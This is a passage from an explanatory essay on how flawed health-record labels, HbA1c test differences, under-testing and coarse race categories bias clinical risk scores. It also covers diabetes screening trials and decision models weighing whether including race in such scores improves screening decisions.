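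Suppose that a share m of real cases never reaches the record and that a share f of healthy people enter it as cases. Among people whose true disease rate is r,

$$\text{observed rate} = (1-m)\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

Missed cases alone can create, hide or reverse a difference between groups. In this invented example, everyone has the same estimated risk, and the record contains 90% of the cases in group A but only 60% of those in group B.

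| True rate, A | True rate, B | Observed rate, A | Observed rate, B | Effect of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% | Creates a gap |
| 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% | Hides a gap |
| 2.0% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% | Reverses a gap |

Mislabeling even a small share of healthy people can substantially inflate the observed rate of a rare disease, because most people don't have it. If the true rate is 1% and the test wrongly labels 0.5% of healthy people as having the disease, the observed rate is about 1.5%, which is the diabetes screening threshold.

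### HbA1c and blood glucose

HbA1c measures how much glucose has attached to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The result depends on both blood glucose and how long the red cells live, so two people with the same blood glucose can have different results.

*Effect of ethnicity on HbA1c levels in individuals without diabetes* (Cavagnolli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2017) pooled 12 studies totaling 49,238 adults. Compared with White adults, average HbA1c was 0.26 percentage points higher in Black adults (95% interval 0.18 to 0.33), 0.24 points higher in Asian adults (0.16 to 0.33) and 0.08 points higher in Latino adults (0.06 to 0.10). The difference for Latino adults was similar across studies, but the differences for Black and Asian adults varied by more than chance would explain.

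Higher glucose accounts for some of this. In one large British study in the pool, South Asian participants had higher glucose as well as higher HbA1c. But in a Memphis study of people with normal glucose, HbA1c averaged 5.7% in Black participants and 5.5% in White participants, although the Black participants had slightly lower glucose. *HbA1c Performance in African Descent Populations in the United States*, a review, describes a similar difference of 0.19 percentage points among people whose glucose tolerance tests showed no diabetes. It also cites evidence that sickle cell trait, an inherited variant of haemoglobin, does not explain the difference.

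A difference of a quarter of a point matters because it can push more people without diabetes past the 6.5% cut-off. Suppose HbA1c among people without diabetes follows a bell curve with an average of 5.5% and a standard deviation of 0.35 points. About 0.2% of them will have a result of 6.5% or more. If the whole curve moves up by 0.26 points, the share rises to about 1.7%. Real distributions aren't exact bell curves, so these figures only show the rough scale. In a clinic, the second test needed to confirm a diagnosis would rule out some of these false cases, but a survey that relies on a single test would count them all.

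An HbA1c label will therefore tend to show more diabetes among Black and South Asian adults, relative to White adults, than a glucose label would. The difference should be much smaller for Hispanic adults. The difference for other Asian groups is uncertain, because all five Asian studies in the pool were of South Asians in Britain. In Singapore, *Ethnicity modifies the relation between fasting plasma glucose and HbA1c* found that at a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL, the diagnostic cut-off, ethnicity accounted for an HbA1c difference of 0.19 to 0.24 points between Chinese adults and Malay or Indian adults. Using HbA1c instead of fasting glucose would classify more Indians and Malays than Chinese as diabetic.

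Glucose isn't obviously the better label. Damage to the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels is what matters to patients, and two of the American studies in the pool found that HbA1c was associated with such damage equally strongly in Black and White people. This favours HbA1c but doesn't settle the matter, because complications would rise with HbA1c at the same pace even if every Black person's reading were 0.26 points too high. Researchers would also need to compare how often complications occur in Black and White people with the same HbA1c.

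HbA1c can also be far too low in people with G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder that usually causes no symptoms. The deficiency shortens the life of red cells, which leaves less time for glucose to attach. In *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025) used genetic data and health records from two British studies with about 510,000 participants. They estimate that 1 in 7 Black men and 1 in 63 Asian men in Britain carry a variant that causes the deficiency, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 White men. Fewer than 1 in 50 of the affected men had been diagnosed.

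Carriers had an average HbA1c 0.9 points below that of other men, with almost the same glucose. A carrier whose HbA1c reads 6.5% may therefore have glucose that would give another man a reading of 7.4%. Since 2011, when HbA1c became the routine diagnostic test in Britain, male carriers have been diagnosed with diabetes an average of 4.1 years later than other men, though the interval is wide (0.6 to 7.7 years). The deficiency may also contribute to the poor performance of HbA1c in sub-Saharan Africa, where the test detects only about half of cases, according to *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance*.

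So an HbA1c label probably classifies some healthy Black men as diabetic and misses some who have diabetes. Comparing group averages would show only the net effect of these two errors.

### People whom nobody tested

A health record lists a disease only if someone looked for it. If 2% of people in two groups have diabetes, and doctors have tested a random 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the records will show rates of 1.2% and 0.8%. A score trained on these records will give lower estimates to members of the group with less testing.

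Chohlas-Wood and colleagues demonstrated this with NHANES data. They trained a score that used age, BMI and race on doctors' diagnoses alone, then checked it against their usual label, which also counts positive blood tests. The score underestimated risk in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic adults. Including race didn't prevent the underestimation, because the race terms fitted the differences in diagnosis.

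The undiagnosed shares given earlier imply that doctors had diagnosed 87.5% of diabetes among White adults aged 35 to 70, about 77% among Black adults and 72% among Asian adults. If these shares hold at every level of risk, a race-aware score trained on diagnoses reaches 1.5% only when the true risk is 1.7% for a White patient, 1.9% for a Black patient and 2.1% for an Asian patient. Checking a score against diagnoses also makes the Asian diabetes rate look about a sixth lower, relative to the White rate, than it is.

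Black and Hispanic patients sometimes have more complete health records than White patients. *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared Florida health records with insurance claims, and counted a patient's record as relatively complete if it contained at least about a fifth of the visits in the claims. Among patients with diabetes codes, 39% of Hispanic, 35% of Black and 20% of White patients had relatively complete records. This was partly because patients insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, had more complete records.

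How researchers define a case can also change a group's apparent disease rate relative to other groups. Huang and colleagues identified type 2 diabetes by repeated diagnosis codes, by a code plus a prescription, or by a code plus an HbA1c of at least 6.5%. Of the 34,130 patients who met at least one definition, only 802 met all three. Hispanic patients made up 16.3% of the cases with a prescription but 11.6% of those with a laboratory result.

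Leaving untested people out of the data doesn't solve the problem, because doctors usually test the patients who worry them. In *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025) simulated patients whose outcomes became known only if doctors sent them on to further care. Among patients whose outcomes stayed hidden, the average calibration error was 0.30 for a score trained only on known outcomes and 0.17 for one that counted patients with unknown outcomes as healthy. A model that also estimated how doctors made their decisions had an error of 0.04, but the simulation followed that model's assumptions, which researchers usually can't check with real patients.

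### Labels that record a bill or a decision

The best-known case of a faulty label is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help to people with complex illnesses. The score predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for future illness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black patients were less likely to get a place than equally ill White patients. Because of unequal access to care, less was spent on treating Black patients, so a score could predict costs accurately and still rank these patients too low.

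Obermeyer and colleagues showed that using a label that measures illness more directly helped. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, studied what to do if cost is the only label available. Using a synthetic copy of the 2019 data, they trained two scores to predict cost, one on 150 inputs, including race, age, sex and past costs, and the other on 128 inputs that described only current health. Selecting patients with the 128-input score identified more of those who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients, regardless of the number of places. The 128-input score left out several kinds of input at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of race.

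Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that adding an input can make predictions of the true outcome worse, on average. This happens when, among people who are alike in the other inputs, the added input is associated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Race can fit this pattern when the recorded outcome is cost and the true outcome is health. Of two patients with the same past bills, the one with poorer access to care is probably sicker but will probably cost less next year.

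For two groups, one can work out the exact boundary. Let d be the true difference in risk between the groups among people with the same other inputs, d′ the difference in the recorded outcome, and q the share of people in one group. Any error in the overall level is the same with or without race. The remaining average squared error is

$$q(1-q)\,d^2 \ \text{ without race} \quad\text{and}\quad q(1-q)\,(d'-d)^2 \ \text{ with it.}$$

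Including race therefore helps if the recorded difference has the same sign as the true one and is less than twice as large. Outside that range, including race makes predictions worse.

This rule helps interpret the emergency study mentioned earlier, *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, by Aidan Licoppe and colleagues (2026), which used 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. Doctors admitted 43.4% of White, 31.1% of Asian, 28.6% of Black and 25.0% of Hispanic patients. Age, symptoms, vital signs and the triage nurse's rating of urgency accounted for much, but not all, of the difference. Adding race as a predictor raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. Shuffling the race labels at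 random largely removed these shifts.

Licoppe and colleagues warn that the race-aware model could lead to missed or delayed admissions, because the share of admitted Black patients it identified fell from 53.5% to 43.2%. But the share of non-admitted Black patients it correctly left unflagged rose from 88.6% to 92.9%. In the validation data, these changes amount to about 735 fewer correct flags and 774 fewer false ones. Roughly half of the patients who lost a flag had been admitted, so these were borderline cases, and the model's overall accuracy in predicting doctors' admission decisions for Black patients hardly changed.

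Whether it was worse for patients depends on whether the doctors' admission decisions were right. Between Black and White patients with similar recorded symptoms, adding race created a gap of about five points in the predicted chance of admission. By the rule above, this brings the estimates closer to real need only if Black patients' need for admission is at least two and a half points lower than White patients'. The data can't show whether it is. The other inputs may not capture how ill a patient looks, and some patients refuse admission or insist on it.

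Past admissions are a fair label for predicting how many beds a hospital will need tonight, but a poor one for deciding who should get a bed, because a model trained on them treats every earlier decision as correct. A better test would follow patients after the decision and compare, for example, deaths among Black and White patients who went home with the same estimated risk. Sadhuka and colleagues made a similar comparison between women and men, using records from the same hospital and deaths in hospital as the outcome. Their model estimated that women entered intensive care at a 5.1% risk of death and men at 4.5%.

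### Errors in the risk factors

Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning" but consider errors in the inputs easier to handle, using the race terms or separate models described earlier.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 200 of every 1,000 people have a parent with a certain disease. Their own risk is 6%, and everyone else's is 1.2%. The first group's records are complete, but the second group's show only 100 of the 200 family histories. The 900 people in the second group with no recorded history therefore include 100 at high risk, which raises the average risk among the 900 to 1.7%. A score fitted to the first group would put their risk at 1.2%, so at a threshold of 1.5% none of them would be offered a test. A race-aware score would estimate 1.7%, and all of them would be offered one. Only better records could identify the 100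 who need it most.

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, by Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson (2024), looked for this effect in colorectal cancer, using data from 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black. Black participants had a higher rate of colorectal cancer than White participants, but a smaller share reported a family history of it (5.9% compared with 8.4%), and a larger share said they didn't know (7.2% compared with 4.4%).

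A reported family history multiplied the odds of developing the cancer within ten years by 1.74 among White participants. Among Black participants the factor was 0.98, so family history predicted nothing. A model without race applied a single factor of 1.26 to everyone, and it underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The race-aware model weighted family history separately in each group and multiplied the estimated odds for Black participants without a known family history by 1.38. It was better calibrated in both groups, but barely better at distinguishing participants who developed the cancer from those who did not. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest estimated risk, up from 66.1% under the model without race.

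The race terms clearly compensated for something, but missing family histories probably weren't the main problem. If family history were as common among Black participants as among White participants (8.4%), fewer than 3% of the Black participants recorded without one would have it. Those missing histories would lower the factor only from 1.74 to about 1.71. To bring it near 1, many of the reported histories would have to be wrong too, or family history would have to matter less among Black participants for some other reason. Chance may also play a part, since the interval for Black participants runs from 0.72 to 1.29. Zink and colleagues got similar results when they counted the "don't know" answers differently and when they added income, education and insurance. They attribute the higher odds for Black participants partly to screening, access to care and environment.

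A race term can't correct an error that affects only some members of a group. QDiabetes, a British score for the ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes, has a version that uses HbA1c as an input. Martin and colleagues applied QDiabetes to two imaginary Black men with identical risk factors, whose estimated risk before any blood test was 48.6%. They then gave one man an HbA1c of 6.2%, the average for men without the G6PD variant who later developed diabetes, and the other 5.6%, the average for carriers who did. The estimates became 71% and 30%. Raising the estimates of all Black men would make them too high for the six in seven who don't carry the variant, and whose HbA1c may already be slightly high for their glucose. Carriers need a genetic test or a glucose test instead.

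In the Florida records, 78% of patients with diabetes codes had no recorded BMI, so a clinic there could not calculate even a score based on age and BMI for most of them.

### Errors in the groups

A race-aware score averages risk across everyone in a broad category such as Asian. Suppose diabetes is nearly twice as common among Indian patients as among Chinese patients of the same age and BMI. If patients with an estimate of 2.0% are half Chinese and half Indian, their true risks might be 1.4% and 2.6%, so the Chinese patients get a test they don't need. At an estimate of 1.2%, the true risks would be 0.84% and 1.56%, and the Indian patients miss a test they should have. A plot with one line for Asian patients would show perfect calibration at both points.

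Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, looked for such hidden differences in 418,000 emergency visits to the same Boston hospital. Patients there can choose a broad category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian – Chinese". The researchers divided four broad groups into 26 narrower ones and tested five scores, which predicted hospital admission, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours.

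For each broad group and each outcome, results for at least one detailed group differed from the broad group's by more than chance would explain. The researchers then compared the variation in performance among the detailed groups within each broad group with the variation among the four broad groups. The variation within groups was larger in 9 of 12 comparisons. It remained larger when they shrank the broad groups to a similar size, so small samples don't explain it.

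These comparisons used discrimination and error rates, which differ between groups even when a score is perfectly calibrated. For example, doctors admitted Brazilian patients, whom the hospital counts as White, less often than other White patients, and the model missed more of the Brazilian patients who were admitted. In a separate check that is more relevant here, Movva and colleagues found that calibration error also varied among the detailed groups. The relationship between symptoms and outcomes also differed, so adding one term for each detailed group would not correct everything.

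Even this hospital recorded only the broad category in 39% of visits by Asian patients and 83% of visits by Black patients. Some detailed groups were also small, with 500 Korean and 859 Indian patients. Patients in one city may also differ from people in the same groups elsewhere.

People of mixed race fit badly into any of these schemes. Zink and colleagues let participants tick several boxes, then counted anyone who ticked "Black" as Black and only those who ticked "White" alone as White. Licoppe and colleagues kept the first word of the hospital's race field, which can hide any further identity, and put 23,700 visits into a mixed category called "Other". These choices hardly affect a study's averages if few people are involved, but they can change what happens to an individual. A 35-year-old with a BMI of 25 and one White and one Asian parent would be above or below a 1.5% diabetes threshold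 depending on which box was ticked.

If a record doesn't include a patient's race, a clinic can use the race-unaware estimate, but that estimate is right on average only if patients with no recorded race come from each group in the same proportions as everyone else. Wrong entries make groups look more alike than they are. For example, if the true rates were 2% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients, but a fifth of the people recorded as Asian were actually White, the observed Asian rate would be 1.8%.

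### How much of the diabetes finding depends on the record

NHANES does its own blood tests, so under-diagnosis can't explain why race-unaware scores underestimate diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic adults in the survey. Relying on diagnoses alone would make the gap between Asian and White adults look smaller.

The choice of blood test is a more serious concern. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues don't name the test behind their label, but they say that the whole survey population took it. This suggests it was HbA1c, because NHANES takes fasting samples from only about half of its participants. HbA1c may overstate diabetes in Asian and Black adults, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. If every undiagnosed case among Asian, Black and Hispanic adults at age 35 and a BMI of 25 were false, and every White case were real, their rates would fall to about 2.8%, 2.7% and 2.3%,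 based on the undiagnosed shares for ages 35 to 70. These are still well above the White rate of 1.4%. This isn't quite a worst case, because doctors' diagnoses often rest on HbA1c too, but even if half of the Asian cases were false, the Asian rate would still be higher than the White rate.

Under the rule for two groups, adding race still brings the estimates for Asian and White adults closer to the truth if the true Asian rate at that age and BMI is above 2.6%. If the true rate is lower, the gap between the two groups is still in the same direction, but a score that includes race would overcorrect for it.

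Decisions close to the threshold are much less secure. The rate of about 1.6% among Asian patients with a race-unaware estimate of 1% would fall below the 1.5% threshold if more than one in sixteen of the cases were false, and screening would no longer be worthwhile. The finding that White patients are over-screened is similarly insecure. The 40-year-old White patient in the earlier example has a risk of 1.3%, and a test that found 16% more cases, as a glucose tolerance test might, would put that patient above 1.5%. However, the threshold comes from the recorded rate among White adults, so it would also rise if researchers recalculated it with the same test.

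Neither Chohlas-Wood and colleagues nor Coots and colleagues report whether the calibration gap depends on which blood test is used. Researchers could check this with the fasting glucose results already in NHANES, though the smaller sample would make estimates near the threshold even less precise.

Accounting for family history doesn't close the gap, but participants reported that history themselves. If Asian, Black or Hispanic participants knew less about their relatives' health, accurate family histories might explain more of the difference than the reported ones did.

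Both NHANES papers report only four racial and ethnic groups. They therefore don't show how large the error is for Chinese, Filipino or Indian Americans, or whether a race-unaware score is too high or too low for people of mixed race.

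## What a wrong screening decision costs patients

An under-screened patient who has diabetes may be diagnosed years late, and an over-screened patient spends time and money on a test that is of little benefit. Trials and follow-up studies give some idea of how much earlier diagnosis helps. Decision models then put the harms of both kinds of error on a common scale.

### Who has diabetes without knowing it

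Drug Topics' *Undiagnosed diabetes may not be as common as thought* reports on an analysis of American survey data from 1988 to 2020 that counted undiagnosed cases only after two abnormal blood tests, as a doctor would. By that standard, about 9.5% of all diabetes was undiagnosed, compared with 20% to 30% in other estimates. In the same analysis, according to CLP Magazine, 0.86% of White, 2.59% of Asian and 3.31% of Mexican American adults had confirmed undiagnosed diabetes. These rates are much lower than those given earlier, but Asian adults are still three times as likely as White adults to have undiagnosed diabetes.

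A better score would reach only some of these people. Undiagnosed diabetes is more common among people who lack access to health care or haven't seen a doctor for over a year, and a clinic can't offer them a test whatever score it uses. Even among adults who met the Task Force's criteria, only 33.4% had a diabetes test between 2016 and 2019, according to *Prevalence of Testing for Diabetes Among US Adults With Overweight or Obesity*. The figure was 74.3% under a broader definition that included random glucose measurements. Many patients evidently have their glucose measured during other care, so someone a score misses may still learn they have diabetes that way.

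The error delays screening for most under-screened patients, because a score that includes age rises as they get older. The race-unaware score estimates risk at 1.15% for the 30-year-old Asian patient from the earlier example and 1.9% for a slightly thinner 40-year-old. At a steady weight, the Asian patient would therefore pass the 1.5% threshold at about 35. If that patient already has diabetes at 30, treatment could start about five years late.

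Over years, high blood glucose damages the large blood vessels, which can lead to heart attacks and strokes, and the small vessels that supply the eyes, kidneys and nerves. *Prediabetes and Type 2 Diabetes* (Jonas, Crotty and colleagues, 2021), the evidence review behind the Task Force's recommendation, describes diabetes as the leading cause of lower-limb amputations among American adults. Diabetes caused more than 80,000 deaths in the United States in 2017. It is much harder to say how much of this harm earlier diagnosis would prevent.

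### Trials of earlier detection

*Screening for type 2 diabetes and population mortality over 10 years (ADDITION-Cambridge)* (Simmons, Echouffo-Tcheugui and colleagues, 2012) reports the larger of the two randomised trials of screening. The trial randomly assigned 33 general practices in eastern England to offer screening or not. The 20,184 participants were 40 to 69 years old, had no known diabetes and had a high risk score. The screening practices invited 15,089 people, of whom 11,737 attended and 466 were diagnosed with diabetes. Over about ten years, the death rate in the screening practices was 1.06 times the rate in the others (95% interval 0.90 to 1.25). Deaths from cardiovascular disease and from diabetes did not clearly differ either.

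The trial makes a large benefit to the whole population unlikely, but it is weak evidence about the benefit to a person with newly found diabetes. Only 466 people, 3% of those in the screening practices, were diagnosed. If their death rate without screening had been twice the average, about 89 of them would have died, compared with more than 1,500 deaths in the screening practices as a whole. Preventing all 89 would have lowered total deaths by about 6%, which is well within the trial's margin of error.

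Comparing people who attend screening with people who don't would be misleading. MDedge's *Mass diabetes screening doesn't change death rates* reports that people who attended in Cambridge were 17% less likely to die than the control patients, and those who refused were 62% more likely. A few blood tests could hardly cause so large a difference. Those who refused were mostly younger, obese men who were less likely to be taking blood pressure drugs, so the two groups probably differed in health from the start.

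The other randomised trial took place at a single practice in Ely, also in eastern England. *Effect of population screening for type 2 diabetes on mortality* (Simmons, Rahman and colleagues, 2010) followed 4,936 people aged 40 to 65, a randomly chosen third of whom had been invited to screening. According to Jonas and colleagues, the screening group's death rate was 0.96 times that of the others (0.77 to 1.20), or 0.79 times after adjustment for differences between the groups (0.63 to 1.00). The trial also gives a rough idea of how much earlier screening detects diabetes. Among 152 people with diabetes who came to a health check 12 years later, those in the screening group had been diagnosed an average of 3.3 years earlier than the others.

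A much larger, non-randomised Danish study also found no benefit. *Effect of population screening for type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular risk factors* (Simmons, Griffin and colleagues, 2017) compared 153,107 people registered with practices that offered screening with about 1.76 million people at other practices. Over nine and a half years, deaths and cardiovascular events were both 0.99 times as frequent in the screening group (0.96 to 1.02). But only 18% of that group attended screening, and 1% were diagnosed with diabetes, so any benefit to those few would barely change the rates for the whole group.

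In Danish prescription records from 2003, 0.44% of the screening group and 0.19% of the unscreened group collected glucose-lowering drugs. By 2008, the unscreened group had caught up, and the share was 2.38% in both. In a companion analysis of only people with diagnosed diabetes, Simmons and co-workers found fewer deaths and cardiovascular events among those from the screening practices. Such a comparison can favour screening even if early treatment has no effect, because screening finds milder cases and follow-up begins earlier in the disease.

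Treatment trials give better reasons to expect a benefit. In the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, which ran from 1977 to 1997, people with recently diagnosed diabetes received either intensive glucose control or conventional care. Deaths among those given insulin or sulfonylureas, an older class of drugs, were no lower than under conventional care after ten years but 13% lower after twenty. Among overweight people taking metformin, deaths were already 36% lower after ten years. If early treatment takes this long to help, the screening trials may have ended too soon. However, most participants in the UK study already had symptoms or another reason to be tested, and screening may find people with less to gain. A trial of 3,057 people whose diabetes was found by screening compared intensive with routine treatment and found no significant difference in deaths or cardiovascular events, even after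 ten years.

A diabetes test can also reveal prediabetes, and there is one long-term result from treating it in Asian patients. In Da Qing, China, 576 people with prediabetes took part in a trial of a six-year lifestyle programme. After 23 years, 28.1% of those in the programme had died, compared with 38.4% of the control group. The participants had an average BMI of only 25.7. Jonas and colleagues warn that the method of randomisation was unclear and that differences in smoking may have favoured the programme. In the larger American Diabetes Prevention Program, lifestyle changes reduced new diabetes by 58% over three years but by only 27% over fifteen. By then, damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves was about equally common in all the trial's groups.

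Little of this evidence concerns the groups whose risk the race-unaware diabetes score underestimates. Most participants in the UK Prospective Diabetes Study were White, and 99% of people in the Danish study were European citizens. The screening trials also enrolled people aged 40 or older, so they can't show what a thin 30-year-old Asian patient would gain from a test.

Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. In *American Family Physician*, Barry (2013) suggested that it might be time to stop screening for diabetes and spend the money on something more effective, such as helping people quit smoking. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Prediabetes and Type 2 Diabetes* (2021) also found the direct evidence inadequate, but recommended screening because treatment and lifestyle programmes work. If Barry is right, the 1.5% threshold is far too low, an Asian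 patient who misses a test is harmed little or not at all, and most people who are tested are over-screened. The trials can't rule this out, but the decision models below assume that finding a case brings considerable benefit.

### What a needless test costs

The harms of a needless diabetes test seem small, though researchers have hardly studied them. None of the trials that Jonas and colleagues reviewed reported on false positives, inconvenience or unnecessary treatment. Three measured anxiety and found no important difference between screened and unscreened people. One found a possible rise in anxiety after six weeks among people who learned that they had diabetes, but not among those with a normal result.

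The total burden of over-screening also depends on how often clinics repeat the test. The 40-year-old White patient in the earlier example has an actual risk of about 1.3%. If that risk rises with age at least as fast as the score's estimates do, it will reach 1.5% within about three years, when the next test would be due. Over-screening from age 40 would then amount to a single blood test.

A test can also lead to expense and physical harm. About a third of American adults have prediabetes, so an over-screened patient is much more likely to be told they have prediabetes than to be wrongly diagnosed with diabetes. *Public health implications of overscreening* criticises American campaigns to find prediabetes because nobody has shown that they improve patients' health. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, agreed to pay up to $450 per person for a lifestyle programme.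 Such programmes can cause minor injuries, and metformin often upsets the stomach. But the follow-up also lowers many of these patients' risk of diabetes.

False alarms are much more serious in cancer screening than in diabetes screening, where a suspicious result usually requires only another blood test. After a suspicious mammogram, a woman needs more images and sometimes a biopsy. After a suspicious lung scan, a patient may wait months for a repeat scan or have a needle biopsy or an operation, which can injure a healthy lung.

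Thresholds don't reflect this difference, because they depend only on the ratio of screening's burden to its benefit. A common threshold for lung scans is 2%, close to the 1.5% for diabetes. A scan is a greater burden on a patient than a blood test, but finding lung cancer early also helps the patient more than finding diabetes early. A wrong decision at the same distance from the threshold therefore does more harm in lung cancer screening.

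### A decision model for diabetes

To compare the two kinds of error, Coots and colleagues set the cost of a diabetes test at 1, including the patient's time, and the benefit of finding a case at 70. For a patient whose actual risk is p, the value of a test is then

$$V(p) = 70p - 1.$$

The net value of a test is zero at a risk of 1/70, or about 1.43%, which matches the usual threshold of about 1.5%. For the Asian patient with a 2% risk, the value is 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.40, so the patient loses a benefit equal to 40% of the cost of a test when the race-unaware score is used. For the White patient with a 1.3% risk, the value is −0.09. If a test costs $100, the figure Coots and colleagues use as an illustration, the two errors cost $40 and $9.

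Patients at higher risk gain far more from a test. At a risk of 13%, roughly the share of American adults with diabetes, a test is worth 8.1. But both versions of the score recommend testing these patients, so including race does not benefit them.

The table shows the average gain from using the race-aware score instead of the race-unaware one. The last column is each group's gain divided by the share of its members whose decision changes.

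| Group | Same decision with both scores | Gain per person | Gain per changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | 0.077 | 0.48 |
| White | 93% | 0.016 | 0.23 |
| Hispanic | 96% | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Black | 97% | 0.0004 | 0.01 |

The average gain across the whole population is 0.015, or $1.50 per person. Among patients whose screening decision changes, the average risk is about 2.1% for Asian patients and 1.1% for White patients. The decision changes for only a few Black and Hispanic patients, and their risk is so close to the threshold that a survey of this size couldn't distinguish their gain from zero.

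Added up over a million Asian adults, the gain from including race is larger, equivalent to finding 1,100 more cases at no extra cost. White adults outnumber Asian adults in the United States by about ten to one, so most of the national gain goes to White people, who avoid unneeded tests. Coots and colleagues still consider the gain per person small enough that good reasons for leaving race out, such as avoiding a loss of trust in medicine, could outweigh it.

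For Asian patients, the race-unaware score is worse than testing everybody. The race-aware score leaves about 7% of them untested. Testing those patients too would mean a loss of at most 1 each, or 0.07 per Asian patient, and probably much less, because some of them have diabetes. Using the race-unaware score instead of the race-aware one means a loss of 0.077 per Asian patient.

Hoessly explains that when the threshold for testing is well below the average disease rate, as it is for diabetes, underestimating risk can leave so many higher-risk people untested that a group would be better off without a score. When the threshold is above the average rate, as it often is for rare diseases, overestimating risk is the greater danger because using the score can then be worse than testing nobody.

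### Why errors near the threshold cost little

The gains are small because harm depends on the distance between a patient's actual risk and the threshold, as the first section explained. Suppose that a score underestimates a group's risk by an amount e near the threshold t. The patients who wrongly miss a test are those with an actual risk between t and t + e. If patients are spread evenly over this range, with f of them per unit of risk, then fe patients get the wrong decision, and they are on average e/2 above the threshold. Measured in found cases, the total loss is

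$$\text{loss} \approx fe \times \frac{e}{2} = \frac{fe^2}{2}.$$

Halving the miscalibration therefore removes three quarters of the harm. The formula also helps explain why Asian patients gain so much more than other groups, since the race-unaware score is most miscalibrated for them.

### Heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in three other diseases. They started with race-aware models that American guidelines or agencies recommend. To remove race, they calculated each person's risk as if that person belonged to each group in turn, then averaged these risks, weighting each by the probability that someone with the same other characteristics belonged to that group.

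Only the lung cancer model concerned a screening test. For heart disease, the decision was whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. For breast cancer, it was whether to take tamoxifen or raloxifene, drugs that can prevent the disease, so the results don't apply directly to mammograms. The heart disease and breast cancer data came from NHANES, and the lung cancer data came from the National Lung Screening Trial. About 90% of the trial's participants were White, and the researchers reweighted the data to resemble the American population.

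Here, treating or scanning a person with the disease adds 1 to net benefit, and every treatment or scan subtracts the threshold. The last two columns give net benefit per 10,000 people.

| Disease | Decision | Threshold | Same decision with both models | Net benefit without race | Extra net benefit with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Statin | 7.5% over 10 years | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
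| Breast cancer | Preventive drug | 1.67% over 5 years | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | CT scan | 2.0% over 5 years | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

On this scale, the gain for diabetes would be about 2.1 per 10,000, about the same as for heart disease. Adding race improves on what the model achieves without it by about 0.5% for heart disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. Dividing each gain by the share of decisions that change shows that the patients whose decisions change are close to the threshold, on average about 1 percentage point away for heart disease, 0.35 for lung cancer and 0.16 for breast cancer.

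The group that gained most differed by disease, but it was always the one whose risk the race-unaware model misjudged most. Black people gained most for heart disease, mainly because more of those at high risk would get statins. Asian women gained most for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer, because the race-unaware models overestimated their risk. No group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any disease. For comparison, the diabetes gain for Asian patients is about 11 per 10,000.

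Gaps in the models or the data affect some of these figures. The heart disease model has separate equations only for Black and White people, and doctors use the White equations for everyone else. The study's benchmark therefore treats Asian and Hispanic patients as White, so the study can't show whether a heart disease model that leaves out race misestimates their risk. NHANES doesn't record family history of breast cancer, so the researchers assigned one at random, with a probability that depended on race (12% for White women and 8% for Asian women, for example).

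Averaging race out of a model may also exaggerate the errors. Coots and colleagues note that a model built from scratch without race could include other inputs that partly make up for the omission, though such inputs did not remove the miscalibration in their diabetes data.

### When tests or treatments are rationed

Errors near the threshold do little harm only if patients there are indifferent between being tested and not. When there are too few places for everyone who would benefit, as in organ transplantation, the cut-off depends on the number of places, and people just below it may have a lot to lose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states also used race-aware scores to decide who should get scarce treatments.

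Coots and colleagues calculate that if only half of American adults could get a diabetes test, the cut-off would be a risk of about 6%, although a test would still be worthwhile for anyone above 1.5%. An Asian patient with an estimated risk of 5% and an actual risk of 8% would then miss a test worth 70 × 0.08 − 1 = 4.6, more than ten times the loss in the earlier example. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race in the risk score would then improve outcomes for minority patients about ten times as much as it does without rationing.

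They find a similar effect for statins. If statins were limited to people with a heart disease risk above 12%, about a quarter of those in the study, the race-aware model would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000. That is a 15% increase from the 533 per 10,000 they would get with the race-unaware model.

Much of this gain would be offset by losses to other patients. Suppose the last available test would go to a White patient whose estimated diabetes risk is 6.5% but whose actual risk is 5%. A race-aware score gives it instead to the Asian patient, whose risk is 8%. The Asian patient gains 4.6 and the White patient loses 2.5, so the total gain is 2.1. When the number of tests is fixed, the total gain depends on the difference in risk between the patient who gains a test and the one who loses it, not on how far each is from the point of indifference. The case for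 including race when tests are rationed therefore rests largely on the principle that the people at highest risk should come first. A less accurate score violates that principle, and in these examples minority patients lose the most.

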